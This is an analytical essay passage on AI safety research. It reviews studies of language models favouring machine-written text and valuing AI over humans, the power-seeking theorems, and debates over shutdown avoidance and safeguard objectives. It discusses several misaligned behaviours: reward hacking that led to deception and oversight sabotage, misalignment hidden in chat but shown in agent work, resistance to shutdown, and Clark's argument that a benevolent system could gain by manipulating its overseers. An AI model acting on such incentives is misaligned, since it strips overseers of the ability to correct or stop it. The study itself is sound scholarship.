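In the experiments so far, researchers altered the models. Others have looked for a bias against people in models as developers released them. The best-known result comes from Laurito and colleagues, who published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 after a preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024). For each of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, they collected a description by a person and descriptions by five language models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders.

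People made some of the same choices. Human judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones only 36 per cent of the time, while the five models chose them 77 to 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models didn't prefer GPT-4's descriptions simply because they were better. In all the comparisons between models and people on products, the models chose machine-written text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. The models' preference was weaker for research papers and films, where they chose the machine-written text a little over 60 per cent of the time on average.

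*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed these data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. On products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8 per cent of the time and those of the other four models 77.5 per cent of the time. Over all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. The models therefore don't seem to favour their own text in particular, though they share a preference for text written by models.

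Żatuchin also confirms that the models were unreliable judges. In a typical run for which the order of the descriptions was recorded, the model chose by order alone on 40 per cent of the items, picking the first description both times or the second both times. Since every pair appeared in both orders, this pulls the results towards 50 per cent and makes the preference for machine-written text look weaker than it would in a model that judged the descriptions by their content.

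The preprint describes the result as a possible form of discrimination against humans in general. That reasonably describes what could happen if companies used such models to choose suppliers or rank job applications. Someone who wrote their own application would be at a disadvantage, even if a human reader would have preferred it.

It is less clear that the models disfavour humans *as such*. They may favour a familiar style, in which case a person who wrote like a chatbot would benefit and a model that wrote like a person would not. In support of this explanation, Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that language models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Changing only the stated author of a text could separate the two explanations. If marks fell when the text was attributed to a human, the models would be biased against people, but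 if marks stayed the same, the harm to human writers would be a side effect of a preference about prose.

The finding is also getting old. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Żatuchin used the original results without testing newer models. Current models may not have the same preference to the same degree.

### How models weigh human and AI welfare

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models more directly what they value. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They used many such choices to work out a utility for each outcome.

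Since models don't always give the same answer, the method treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers look for the values that best fit a model's choices. They can then calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

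Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the largest almost never had circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have real value systems and don't merely repeat opinions from their training data. They also report that some models value themselves above humans and that some have values opposed to those of particular individuals.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training can produce a bias in favour of AI. But most people value themselves more than others to some extent, and that is different from wishing others harm. A model that valued people's welfare, but less than its own, could be dangerous when the two conflicted and harmless otherwise, like the warehouse system that counted injuries as bad but still disabled the stop.

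Consistent answers also don't show that the preferences guide what a model does. A good actor who plays a selfish robot will give consistent answers in character, and a model that has learned how AI characters usually talk could do the same. In the ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, the models' stated values differed from the values they acted on.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's answers stay the same when it is doing a task. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50. Sometimes they asked the question on its own, and sometimes they made the choice part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The models could reason for a few hundred words before answering.

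The broad order of the outcomes mostly stayed the same, but the exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. If the bare question implied that a model valued one AI system as much as ten people, a change of that size would make it about four people or about 25. The answers were least stable on the subjects that matter most here, including trade-offs between harms and the model's own survival. Changes in wording, which earlier studies had used to check their results, had much smaller effects.

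This sensitivity to context was not disappearing as models improved. In a related test, in which models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models and the smallest Llama model was the least. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's attitudes vary with the task, and that the bare question brings out only one of them. A very strong preference for AI over humans might still appear in every context, but a single exchange rate from a bare question is not a good estimate of how a model would treat people at work.

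### Power as something a model likes

A model could also learn to value power from training. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, suggests that AI agents might come to prefer power for its own sake as well as a means to other goals. A reader of his post compares this to having only a hammer, because if taking control helped with most training tasks, a system might keep doing it even where it didn't help.

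This problem would differ from that of Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person only because that person might switch it off. Suppose the warehouse system had practised on thousands of simulated businesses in which it did better whenever it controlled more of the supply chain. A system that had learned only that control is useful would leave the neighbouring warehouse alone when it had no need for it, but one that had learned to like control might try to take the warehouse over even if it already had everything it needed for its own orders. People would be in that system's way more often, even though it had nothing against them.

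In a comment on Turner's post, the writer Gwern objected that he could see no difference between such a drive and the ordinary instrumental kind, and that the behaviour Turner predicted seemed to have appeared already. The two would look the same whenever power was useful, which may be most of the time. They would differ in cases like the neighbouring warehouse. They would also need different remedies, because persuading a system that it doesn't need more power works only if it wanted the power for something else. Turner's suggestion is plausible, but it is a prediction about what training might do. The villainous features that Vetter and colleagues found show that models can represent a love of power, but not that an agent has acquired one from its tasks.

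### How typical the bias is and whether training removes it

Open hostility does not seem typical of models after ordinary training. The copies that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless advice almost never gave a misaligned answer, and GPT-4o remained well behaved after training on correct answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on health advice became misaligned only when at least 25 per cent of the answers were wrong, and models trained on code only when at least 75 per cent were. A developer would have to be careless or unlucky to include so many wrong answers by accident.

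But harmful training data can look harmless. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can give unsafe or discriminatory answers after fine-tuning on material that was acceptable in its original context, so checking the examples one by one may not be enough. Reinforcement learning is a more worrying source of misalignment, because models sometimes discover reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues saw a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored zero on their test of broad misalignment, but it deceived people more often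 and was more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona also became more active in it.

Misalignment learned from bad examples can be very easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on 120 secure ones, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that developers could always correct a bias against humans this easily once they had noticed it.

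Prevention has had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues reportedly avoided the problem by having the model read documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a similar method on Llama 3.3 70B. The model read about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then practised on programming problems it could solve only by cheating. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their stories about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment later, although the stories had worked well on two-choice scenarios.

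Removing the misalignment also worked less well in Anthropic's more realistic case than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. After standard safety training, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

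## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch, but its goal is only one of many, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about most goals. Testing the thesis therefore requires a way to count goals. The 2019 debate between Russell, LeCun and Zador lacked one. Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove a theorem on the subject at the time, later called the debate very confused. He thought the participants should have specified the environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective, then argued about how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal.

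### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the theory that the debate had lacked. They start with a Markov decision process whose rewards are unspecified. A policy specifies an action for every state. From any starting state, each policy produces a set of visit counts, one for each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its state's reward. An agent's options are all the sets of counts it could produce, and the reward function determines which of them is best.

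They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V(s, γ) be the value of the best policy from state s under a reward function R, with discount factor γ. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

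Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown the agent stays in one state, so the formula gives its power as 1/2, the average reward of that state. If the agent could instead move to the highest-reward state of nine and stay there, its power would be 9/10, the average of the highest of nine random numbers.

This measure includes options that the agent has no idea how to take, so anyone who can afford a ticket has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. It also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible goal were to be in the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. The definition of power does not by itself imply that agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3,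 yet the second action is twice as likely to be optimal, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition too. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such set of shuffled functions, at least as many support the claim as contradict it. "Most" can therefore mean a bare majority, or even a tie.

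One of their two main results is about keeping options open. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each leading to a region it can reach only through that action. If the options in one region include a relabelled copy of the options in the other, most reward functions favour the region with more options. This is true for any discount factor, but few realistic environments have the exact symmetry the result requires.

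The other result applies to more environments, but only to an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. If one set of final situations contains a relabelled copy of a smaller set, then for most reward functions the agent will end up in the larger set. It therefore tends not to settle in any one particular state, including permanent shutdown, which is a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

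Suppose, for example, that an agent can settle forever in a shutdown state or in any of nine other states. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to the ten states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them, or one in ten. If every arrangement is equally likely, the agent will avoid shutdown nine times out of ten.

Each of the nine other states is also best only one time in ten, so the reward functions are not biased against shutdown in particular. Shutdown differs from the other states because choosing it rules out all the others. The example also includes no people. The nine states might include running a hospital, and an agent that stayed on to do that would count as avoiding shutdown.

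### Dreamland

Suppose 90 harmless states replace the shutdown state, and the agent can move freely among them but can never leave the group. There are now 99 places to settle, and the best of them is in the harmless group in 90 cases out of 99, or about 91 per cent. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to be confined to the harmless group.

Thorstad makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He calls the harmless region Dreamland and imagines the agent spending its time there on internal processes such as counting sheep. If the theorem predicts what agents do, then engineers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dream states are much alike and treat them as one, then the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown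 also loses its support.

A defender could reply that Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and that the world outside the computer can be arranged in far more ways than the inside. But most of those arrangements differ only in details that almost no plausible goal would distinguish, such as the position of a grain of sand. Counting them as separate destinations repeats the mistake that made Dreamland look attractive. The objection therefore succeeds against any forecast that relies on a raw count of states. The theorem is still correct about the environment as described, and an agent with a definite use for staying on, such as the coffee robot, still has a reason to stay on.

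### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad also objects that people who predict catastrophe need to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but the theorem is only about a tendency to avoid shutdown. That tendency mostly helps at a later stage of their argument, by explaining why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to take over.

Turner and colleagues bridge this gap with a conjecture, extrapolated from their results, that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this and don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.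 Gallow's doubt about whether removing people would keep more options open also applies here.

This seems right about the prediction of a takeover, but resistance to shutdown could be serious even in a system with no larger ambitions, because switching a system off is one of the main ways to correct its mistakes. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how the system resists. A robot that can stay on by hiding its plug doesn't need to injure anyone, and the theorem doesn't establish which method would take the least effort.

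### Whether counting predicts what training produces

Thorstad's deepest objection is that shuffled reward functions have little to do with any actual agent. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more dangerous, even though three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the four values would then favour a crime.

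Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

The effect of the number of alternatives depends on how training works. Suppose training makes shutdown 50 times as likely as any particular alternative to be the agent's favourite. With nine alternatives, the agent prefers shutdown 50 times out of 59, or 85 per cent of the time. With a million alternatives, it prefers shutdown about once in 20,000. But if the agent has learned a general lesson, such as that shutdown is better than harming people, every harmful alternative becomes less likely to be its favourite, and it hardly matters how many there are.

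Thorstad expects AI systems to learn general lessons of this kind, because even very imperfect moral learning would be enough for a superintelligent system to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. It is more plausible that the system would understand this than that it would act on it.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system finds the best policy for a complicated environment, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that an agent does so with the assumption that it is retargetable. This roughly means that changing the settings of the agent's decision procedure can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

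A simplified Pac-Man who can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple illustrates this. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry sends him to the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple sends him to the apple. So for each utility function that favours death, two others favour survival. In general, if every setting that leads to one group of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to another group, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second group as to the first. This gives the nine-to-one ratio in the example with ten states, where the earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown.

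The result covers some very simple procedures. One picks an outcome at random. Another reads a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. Both usually survive, so both tend to seek power in the technical sense, although neither has a drive for power. Meeting the technical definition therefore doesn't show whether a system has such a drive or only follows a statistical pattern like this one.

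The result also depends on what the settings apply to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most of them favour the ladder. If they depend only on the first action, at least four times as many favour a fatal action as favour the safe one. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their conclusion is less worrying for agents whose rewards depend only on their actions, but point out that such agents would be less useful.

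"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents, whose behavior can be redirected by changing their reward. DQN, an early learning algorithm for video games, could not find its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward could send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, could explore the whole level. If an agent that can leave the room stays because it values the key there, swapping the values it places on keys and swords will make it leave to look for a sword. According to the paper, the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

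Customers want AI systems that they can direct to many different tasks. But it might still be very hard to make such a system violate its prohibitions, just as a good accountant will work for almost any client but won't falsify the books for any of them. Turner and Tadepalli list aligned systems and systems that aren't retargetable as exceptions to their concern. The practical question is whether training can produce a system that will take on many tasks but won't use prohibited means to do them.

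### Agents that have learned their goals

There is another gap between the theorems and trained systems. Turner himself has argued that reward changes a network during training, but that the network need not end up pursuing it. More than one goal may fit the same training, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests.

Krakovna and Kramar apply the theory to this case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals compatible with training, meaning those that would have given the agent the same rewards on its training data. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown. For a goal that favours shutdown, they swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state the agent can keep returning to. The swap doesn't change the rewards on the training data, so the new goal is also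 compatible with training.

The swap favors avoiding shutdown, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the reward for waiting at every step. Suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 50, waiting in a certain room gives 1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Waiting forever is then worth 10 in total, so the agent accepts shutdown. After the swap, waiting forever is worth 500 and shutdown only 1, so the agent avoids shutdown. If shutdown had instead given a reward of 5, the agent would avoid it both before the swap, when waiting forever is worth 10, and after, when it is worth 50. It is therefore easier for the swap to turn an agent that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it than to do the reverse. This depends on a discount factor high enough for the repeated rewards to add up.

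This answers Thorstad better than the original theorem does, because it starts from goals that could have survived training. It shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. But Krakovna and Kramar still need an assumption about which of the goals compatible with training an agent is likely to learn. A network that has seen thousands of examples of systems accepting correction might also accept being shut down with a new off switch, even if a different goal would have fitted its training data just as well.

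### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney considers these theorems too narrow to support a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. They assume, for instance, a particular kind of goal, in which the agent adds up rewards over time. In his own model, the agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Its utility function can rank those outcomes in any way. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and the agent's power at any point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can still bring about.

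In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another because it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with the extra lotteries. If those lotteries let the agent do better whatever its goals are, it is practically certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, which a surviving agent could also choose. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

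Real choices are rarely this clear, since taking one path usually closes off part of another. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. If a relabelled copy of the smaller set fits inside the larger one without touching its boundary, a random agent is still more likely to choose the larger set, but no longer certain to.

However, he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the others sharing the remaining 75 per cent. The table gives the probability that each of two kinds of agent will get an outcome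 it likes.

| Kind of agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. If we know nothing about which outcomes an agent favours, it could be either kind, so we need to know more about its goals to predict its choice. This makes it harder to predict, from the usefulness of power alone, what an AI system will do when it has to give up one kind of power to gain another.

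### Near-absolute power

The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, because absolute power would let it get whatever it wants. Absolute power is unrealistic, but a position close to it is almost as attractive.

Whether an agent would try to seize power still depends on its chance of success and on what it can expect if it doesn't try. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it can expect 0.8 from living peacefully among people, it will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If it can expect only 0.3, a chance above 30 per cent is enough. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about a superintelligence with a good chance of near-absolute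 power than about systems in a world like the present one, where no one can hope for such power and trying to get it has serious drawbacks. He doesn't calculate how likely a random agent is to take such a gamble, though he regards this as one of the most interesting open questions.

He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with any one person's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the rest. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. An AI system could therefore gain a great deal of power without conflict if it shared people's goals, but there is no reason to expect that it would if its goals were random.

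### The veto argument

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) claims to avoid this counting. The argument starts from the fact that people can override an AI system. Let X be how fully the system expects to achieve its goal if nobody overrides it, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when they do. The system can then expect X − vL. Whatever the goal is, this rises as v falls, so the system has a reason to want people to override it less often.

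Suppose the warehouse system would dispatch 1,000 orders if left alone, but there is a 5 per cent chance that managers will intervene and reduce the total by 400. Its expected total is 980 orders. Reducing the chance of intervention to 1 per cent would raise that to 996. The same calculation works for paperclips or chess games. Clark is right that the result doesn't require a distribution over goals, and Russell's calculation for the coffee robot didn't require one either.

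The argument holds only if the system's goal requires it to keep running and does not itself depend on human welfare, and if the system sees no value in correction. If the managers' interventions usually caught its mistakes and saved 100 orders on average, L would be negative, and the system would want more oversight. Clark's proof does not depend on how goals and beliefs are distributed, but applying it to actual AI systems does. One has to know how many of them have settled goals of this kind and are this confident in their own competence. Clark grants that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are stated, and that people disagree about how common such systems are.

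The argument also shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The warehouse system gains 16 orders from fewer interventions, so it would leave the managers alone if influencing them meant losing 20 orders.

Clark's more original point is that a system that values human welfare, though it would have no reason to kill everyone, might still manipulate the few people who can override it. Suppose that 1,000 overseers control a system that serves eight billion people, and that the system gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Even if manipulation ruined the overseers' lives, it would reduce total welfare by only one eight-millionth. The system would gain by manipulating them if it expected that being interrupted less often would raise total welfare by more than that, after accounting for any other losses.

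Humans would then lose control to a benevolent system, one neither hostile nor indifferent to them. Whether this happens depends on what the system counts as welfare. If it counts living under a power that nobody can correct as bad in itself, then manipulating its overseers harms all eight billion people, and the harm is no longer small just because the overseers are few. The incentive to manipulate them is also weakest for a well-behaved system, because its overseers seldom need to step in and so hinder it very little.

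## Whether an objective can be specified so that the pressure does not arise

The power-seeking theorems describe what an agent would do given its rewards, but in practice designers choose those rewards. If they could write an objective under which an agent never gained by resisting people, it would matter much less how many other objectives lead to trouble. In 2019, LeCun and Russell argued about whether a coffee robot would attack anybody, but their more basic disagreement was about whether designers could write such an objective.

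### LeCun's safeguards and Russell's reply

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that Russell's robot belongs to a fantasy world where engineers can design a superintelligent machine but give it a moronic objective. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give such a machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that penalise or forbid harmful means. He compared this to building cars without brakes.

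LeCun had several other reasons for not worrying. He argued that the robot's incentive to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only incompetent designers would leave out a way to add new terms to its objective when they noticed bad behaviour. In his view, even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses, which have no intelligence. He also thought that humanity had practised on this problem for millennia by educating children and passing laws for people, companies and governments. Machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can change their objectives directly, whereas laws can only threaten people with punishment.

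The AI researcher Francesca Rossi likewise asked why anyone would build a robot that didn't understand that a human life is worth more than coffee. Russell answered that designers build misaligned machines all the time, because they treat the objective as fixed and known. His examples included Facebook's click measures and Google's photo-labelling software, which had tagged a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google had trained the software to minimise the total number of errors, as if every error were equally bad. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that an objective can't include every caveat because there are too many, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

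Russell's examples are a good reply to the charge of stupidity, because the engineers at Facebook and Google were not stupid. LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable. He said nobody can foresee all the effects of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell might agree on this, but that they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that could not be changed and enough power to threaten humanity. That seems a fair description of the dispute, and it means LeCun's case depends less on getting the safeguard terms right the first time than on being able to change them later.

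LeCun also claimed that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell's counterexample was climate change, which nobody designed and fossil-fuel companies made worse by maximising profit. The example refutes the claim as LeCun stated it, but it is weaker evidence about software because companies consist of people who could have chosen differently.

Bengio thought the two sides might simply tolerate different amounts of risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people could fix misaligned objectives, and Russell did not. Bengio also worried that someone might release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed, even if safe designs existed. LeCun's confidence in designers would have to be justified for everyone able to build such a system.

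### A penalty that enough coffee outweighs

Suppose again that each cup is worth 1 to the coffee robot and the human has a 0.01 chance of switching it off, but the designer now adds a safeguard term that subtracts 50 for harming the human. For one cup, harming the human is worth 1 − 50 = −49 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, so the penalty is easily large enough to deter harm.

Now suppose that the robot's job is to deliver N cups, and that a shutdown at the start would lose all of them:

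Harm the human: N − 50

Leave the human alone: 0.99N

The robot does better by harming the human if 0.01N is more than 50, so for any job of more than 5,000 cups. If the human might instead switch the robot off before each cup, with the same 0.01 chance every time, the expected loss grows much faster. A robot with 120 cups to deliver would lose just over 50 of them on average, so it would do better by harming the human.

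The designer could raise the penalty to 5,000, but with a 1% chance of shutdown, a job of more than 500,000 cups would outweigh that too. In general, for a penalty C and a chance of shutdown p, causing harm gives the robot a higher expected score when the number of cups N is greater than C/p. LeCun's comparison with brakes is therefore misleading, because a car's brakes work however much the driver would gain by arriving early, while a penalty inside an objective no longer deters the robot when the job is big enough.

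LeCun could reply that the designer should also limit the total reward the robot can earn. If the robot gets no credit beyond 1,000 cups, a 0.01 chance of shutdown means an expected loss of at most 10, which a penalty of 50 outweighs. Discounting can have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 per cup, even an endless supply of coffee is worth no more than 100, so the same chance of shutdown means an expected loss of at most 1. A fixed penalty can therefore be enough if the rest of the objective is bounded and the designer has judged the sizes of the penalty and the bound correctly. LeCun's remark that the robot loses interest in survival after delivering the coffee fits such an objective, but not an order for coffee every morning for ever.

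The penalty also covers only what the designer thought to include. A robot that loses 50 points for injuring someone loses none for locking the kitchen door. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted a more general warning from Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. A delivery robot scored on speed alone may pass a centimetre from people's elbows, because giving them more room would take longer.

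Some harms are also hard to measure. In the debate, Russell pointed out that governments can measure and tax pollution, but can hardly put a figure on the damage when a system manipulates people's preferences. A safeguard term for manipulation would need such a figure or a proxy for it.

### What a strict prohibition costs

A designer could forbid harm instead of assigning it a finite penalty. One way is to have the robot compare plans first by their probability of harm and consider coffee only when two plans are tied. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean because no number of cups can outweigh one injury. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for them.

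The robot would probably not fetch any coffee either. Suppose carrying a hot cup past someone has a one-in-a-million chance of scalding them, and staying in the cupboard has a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting anyone. If avoiding harm strictly outranks fetching coffee, the robot will always stay in the cupboard. It would even use up all its resources to reduce the risk from one in a billion to one in two billion. If the prohibition also covered harms it failed to prevent, it might keep people away from the stairs in case they fell.

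The designer could forbid only plans whose risk is above some threshold, such as one in a million per trip. The robot could then work, but if it made a million trips just below the threshold, someone would probably get scalded. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but the robot would have to stop working once it reached the limit. Either limit also depends on the robot's own risk estimates. In the warehouse example, the system that discounted the workers' warnings could exceed a risk limit even though its own estimate was well below it.

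People manage with a different kind of rule, such as the law that forbids drivers to run someone over deliberately but allows driving, which puts everyone on the road at some risk. A robot that could distinguish harm it uses as a means from harm it merely risks might carry coffee past the human but refuse to press the button. This seems the most promising form of prohibition, although it would not stop the robot from building Zador's forcefield around its switch, because the forcefield injures nobody.

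### Why a full cauldron is not enough

Bounding the objective has its own problem, which made Mickey Mouse's broomstick flood the workshop in the cartoon that Soares (2017) discusses in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. Mickey's objective gives the broom 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with nothing extra for each bucket.

The objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry workshop. Even a broom that is 99.9 per cent certain of success will use any spare resources to become a little more certain, because there may be a leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Suppose each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. The probability of success rises from 0.999 to 0.9995, then 0.99975, but never reaches 1, so another bucket always increases it. Soares told Nautilus that the broom's fault is fulfilling its task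 too well, not rebelling.

This weakens the reply that designers could simply avoid open-ended objectives. Soares adds that even a system with a properly limited goal may contain parts with unlimited ones, such as minimising memory use. A designer who doesn't know about these parts can't rely on the limits of the overall goal.

Mickey wanted the broom to "not try too hard", as Soares puts it. This is easy to tell a person, but each of the several ways to write it into an objective leaves something out.

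### Limits on time, effort and side effects

The simplest fix is a small penalty for effort, which can end a task that would otherwise go on forever. If the broom loses 0.0001 points for each bucket, the next three buckets are still worth adding because they gain it 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125 points. The fourth would gain it only 0.0000625, so the broom stops after three.

A penalty on effort works only if it covers every kind of effort. If it counts only the work a system does itself, the system can create a second one to do the work instead. Charging for electricity or computing time leaves a similar gap if the system can get someone else to pay. Time limits are easier to enforce, and a system has less to gain from seizing control of anything if its task ends soon. But a robot with two minutes left may push past people it would otherwise have waited for.

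Limits on side effects deal with the damage more directly. They usually work by predicting what the world would be like if the system did nothing, then subtracting points for how far its plan would depart from that. One version, called attainable utility preservation, subtracts points when an action changes how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. It would discourage the warehouse system from taking over the supply chain even if nobody had listed supply chains among the things to leave alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a penalty of this kind in a small set of utilities and aims to show that, in a simple model, the set guarantees corrigibility, meaning that the system lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper defines an off switch as working in a given situation if, when the system waits and the human says "off", the system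 ends up off.

People use AI systems to change things, so the penalty also applies to effects they want. If a medical system saves a patient who would have died, the patient's survival and everything the patient does afterwards are large departures from what would have happened otherwise. The designer has to either list the wanted effects and exempt them from the penalty, or set the penalty low enough for the system to be useful. If the penalty is low and the task is large, the gain from a harmful plan may exceed the penalty, as with the 5,000 cups of coffee.

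Russell suggested in the debate that systems should be "minimally invasive" and leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear. Designers would then not have to list every harm in advance. The system would still need to know which things people have a settled opinion about, and it might have to ask about almost everything at first.

### Changing the objective later

Much of LeCun's case depends on whether a capable system would allow its designers to correct it, because he expected them to make mistakes and then fix them. Soares examines the simplest possible correction, a suspend button that changes the broom's goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended.

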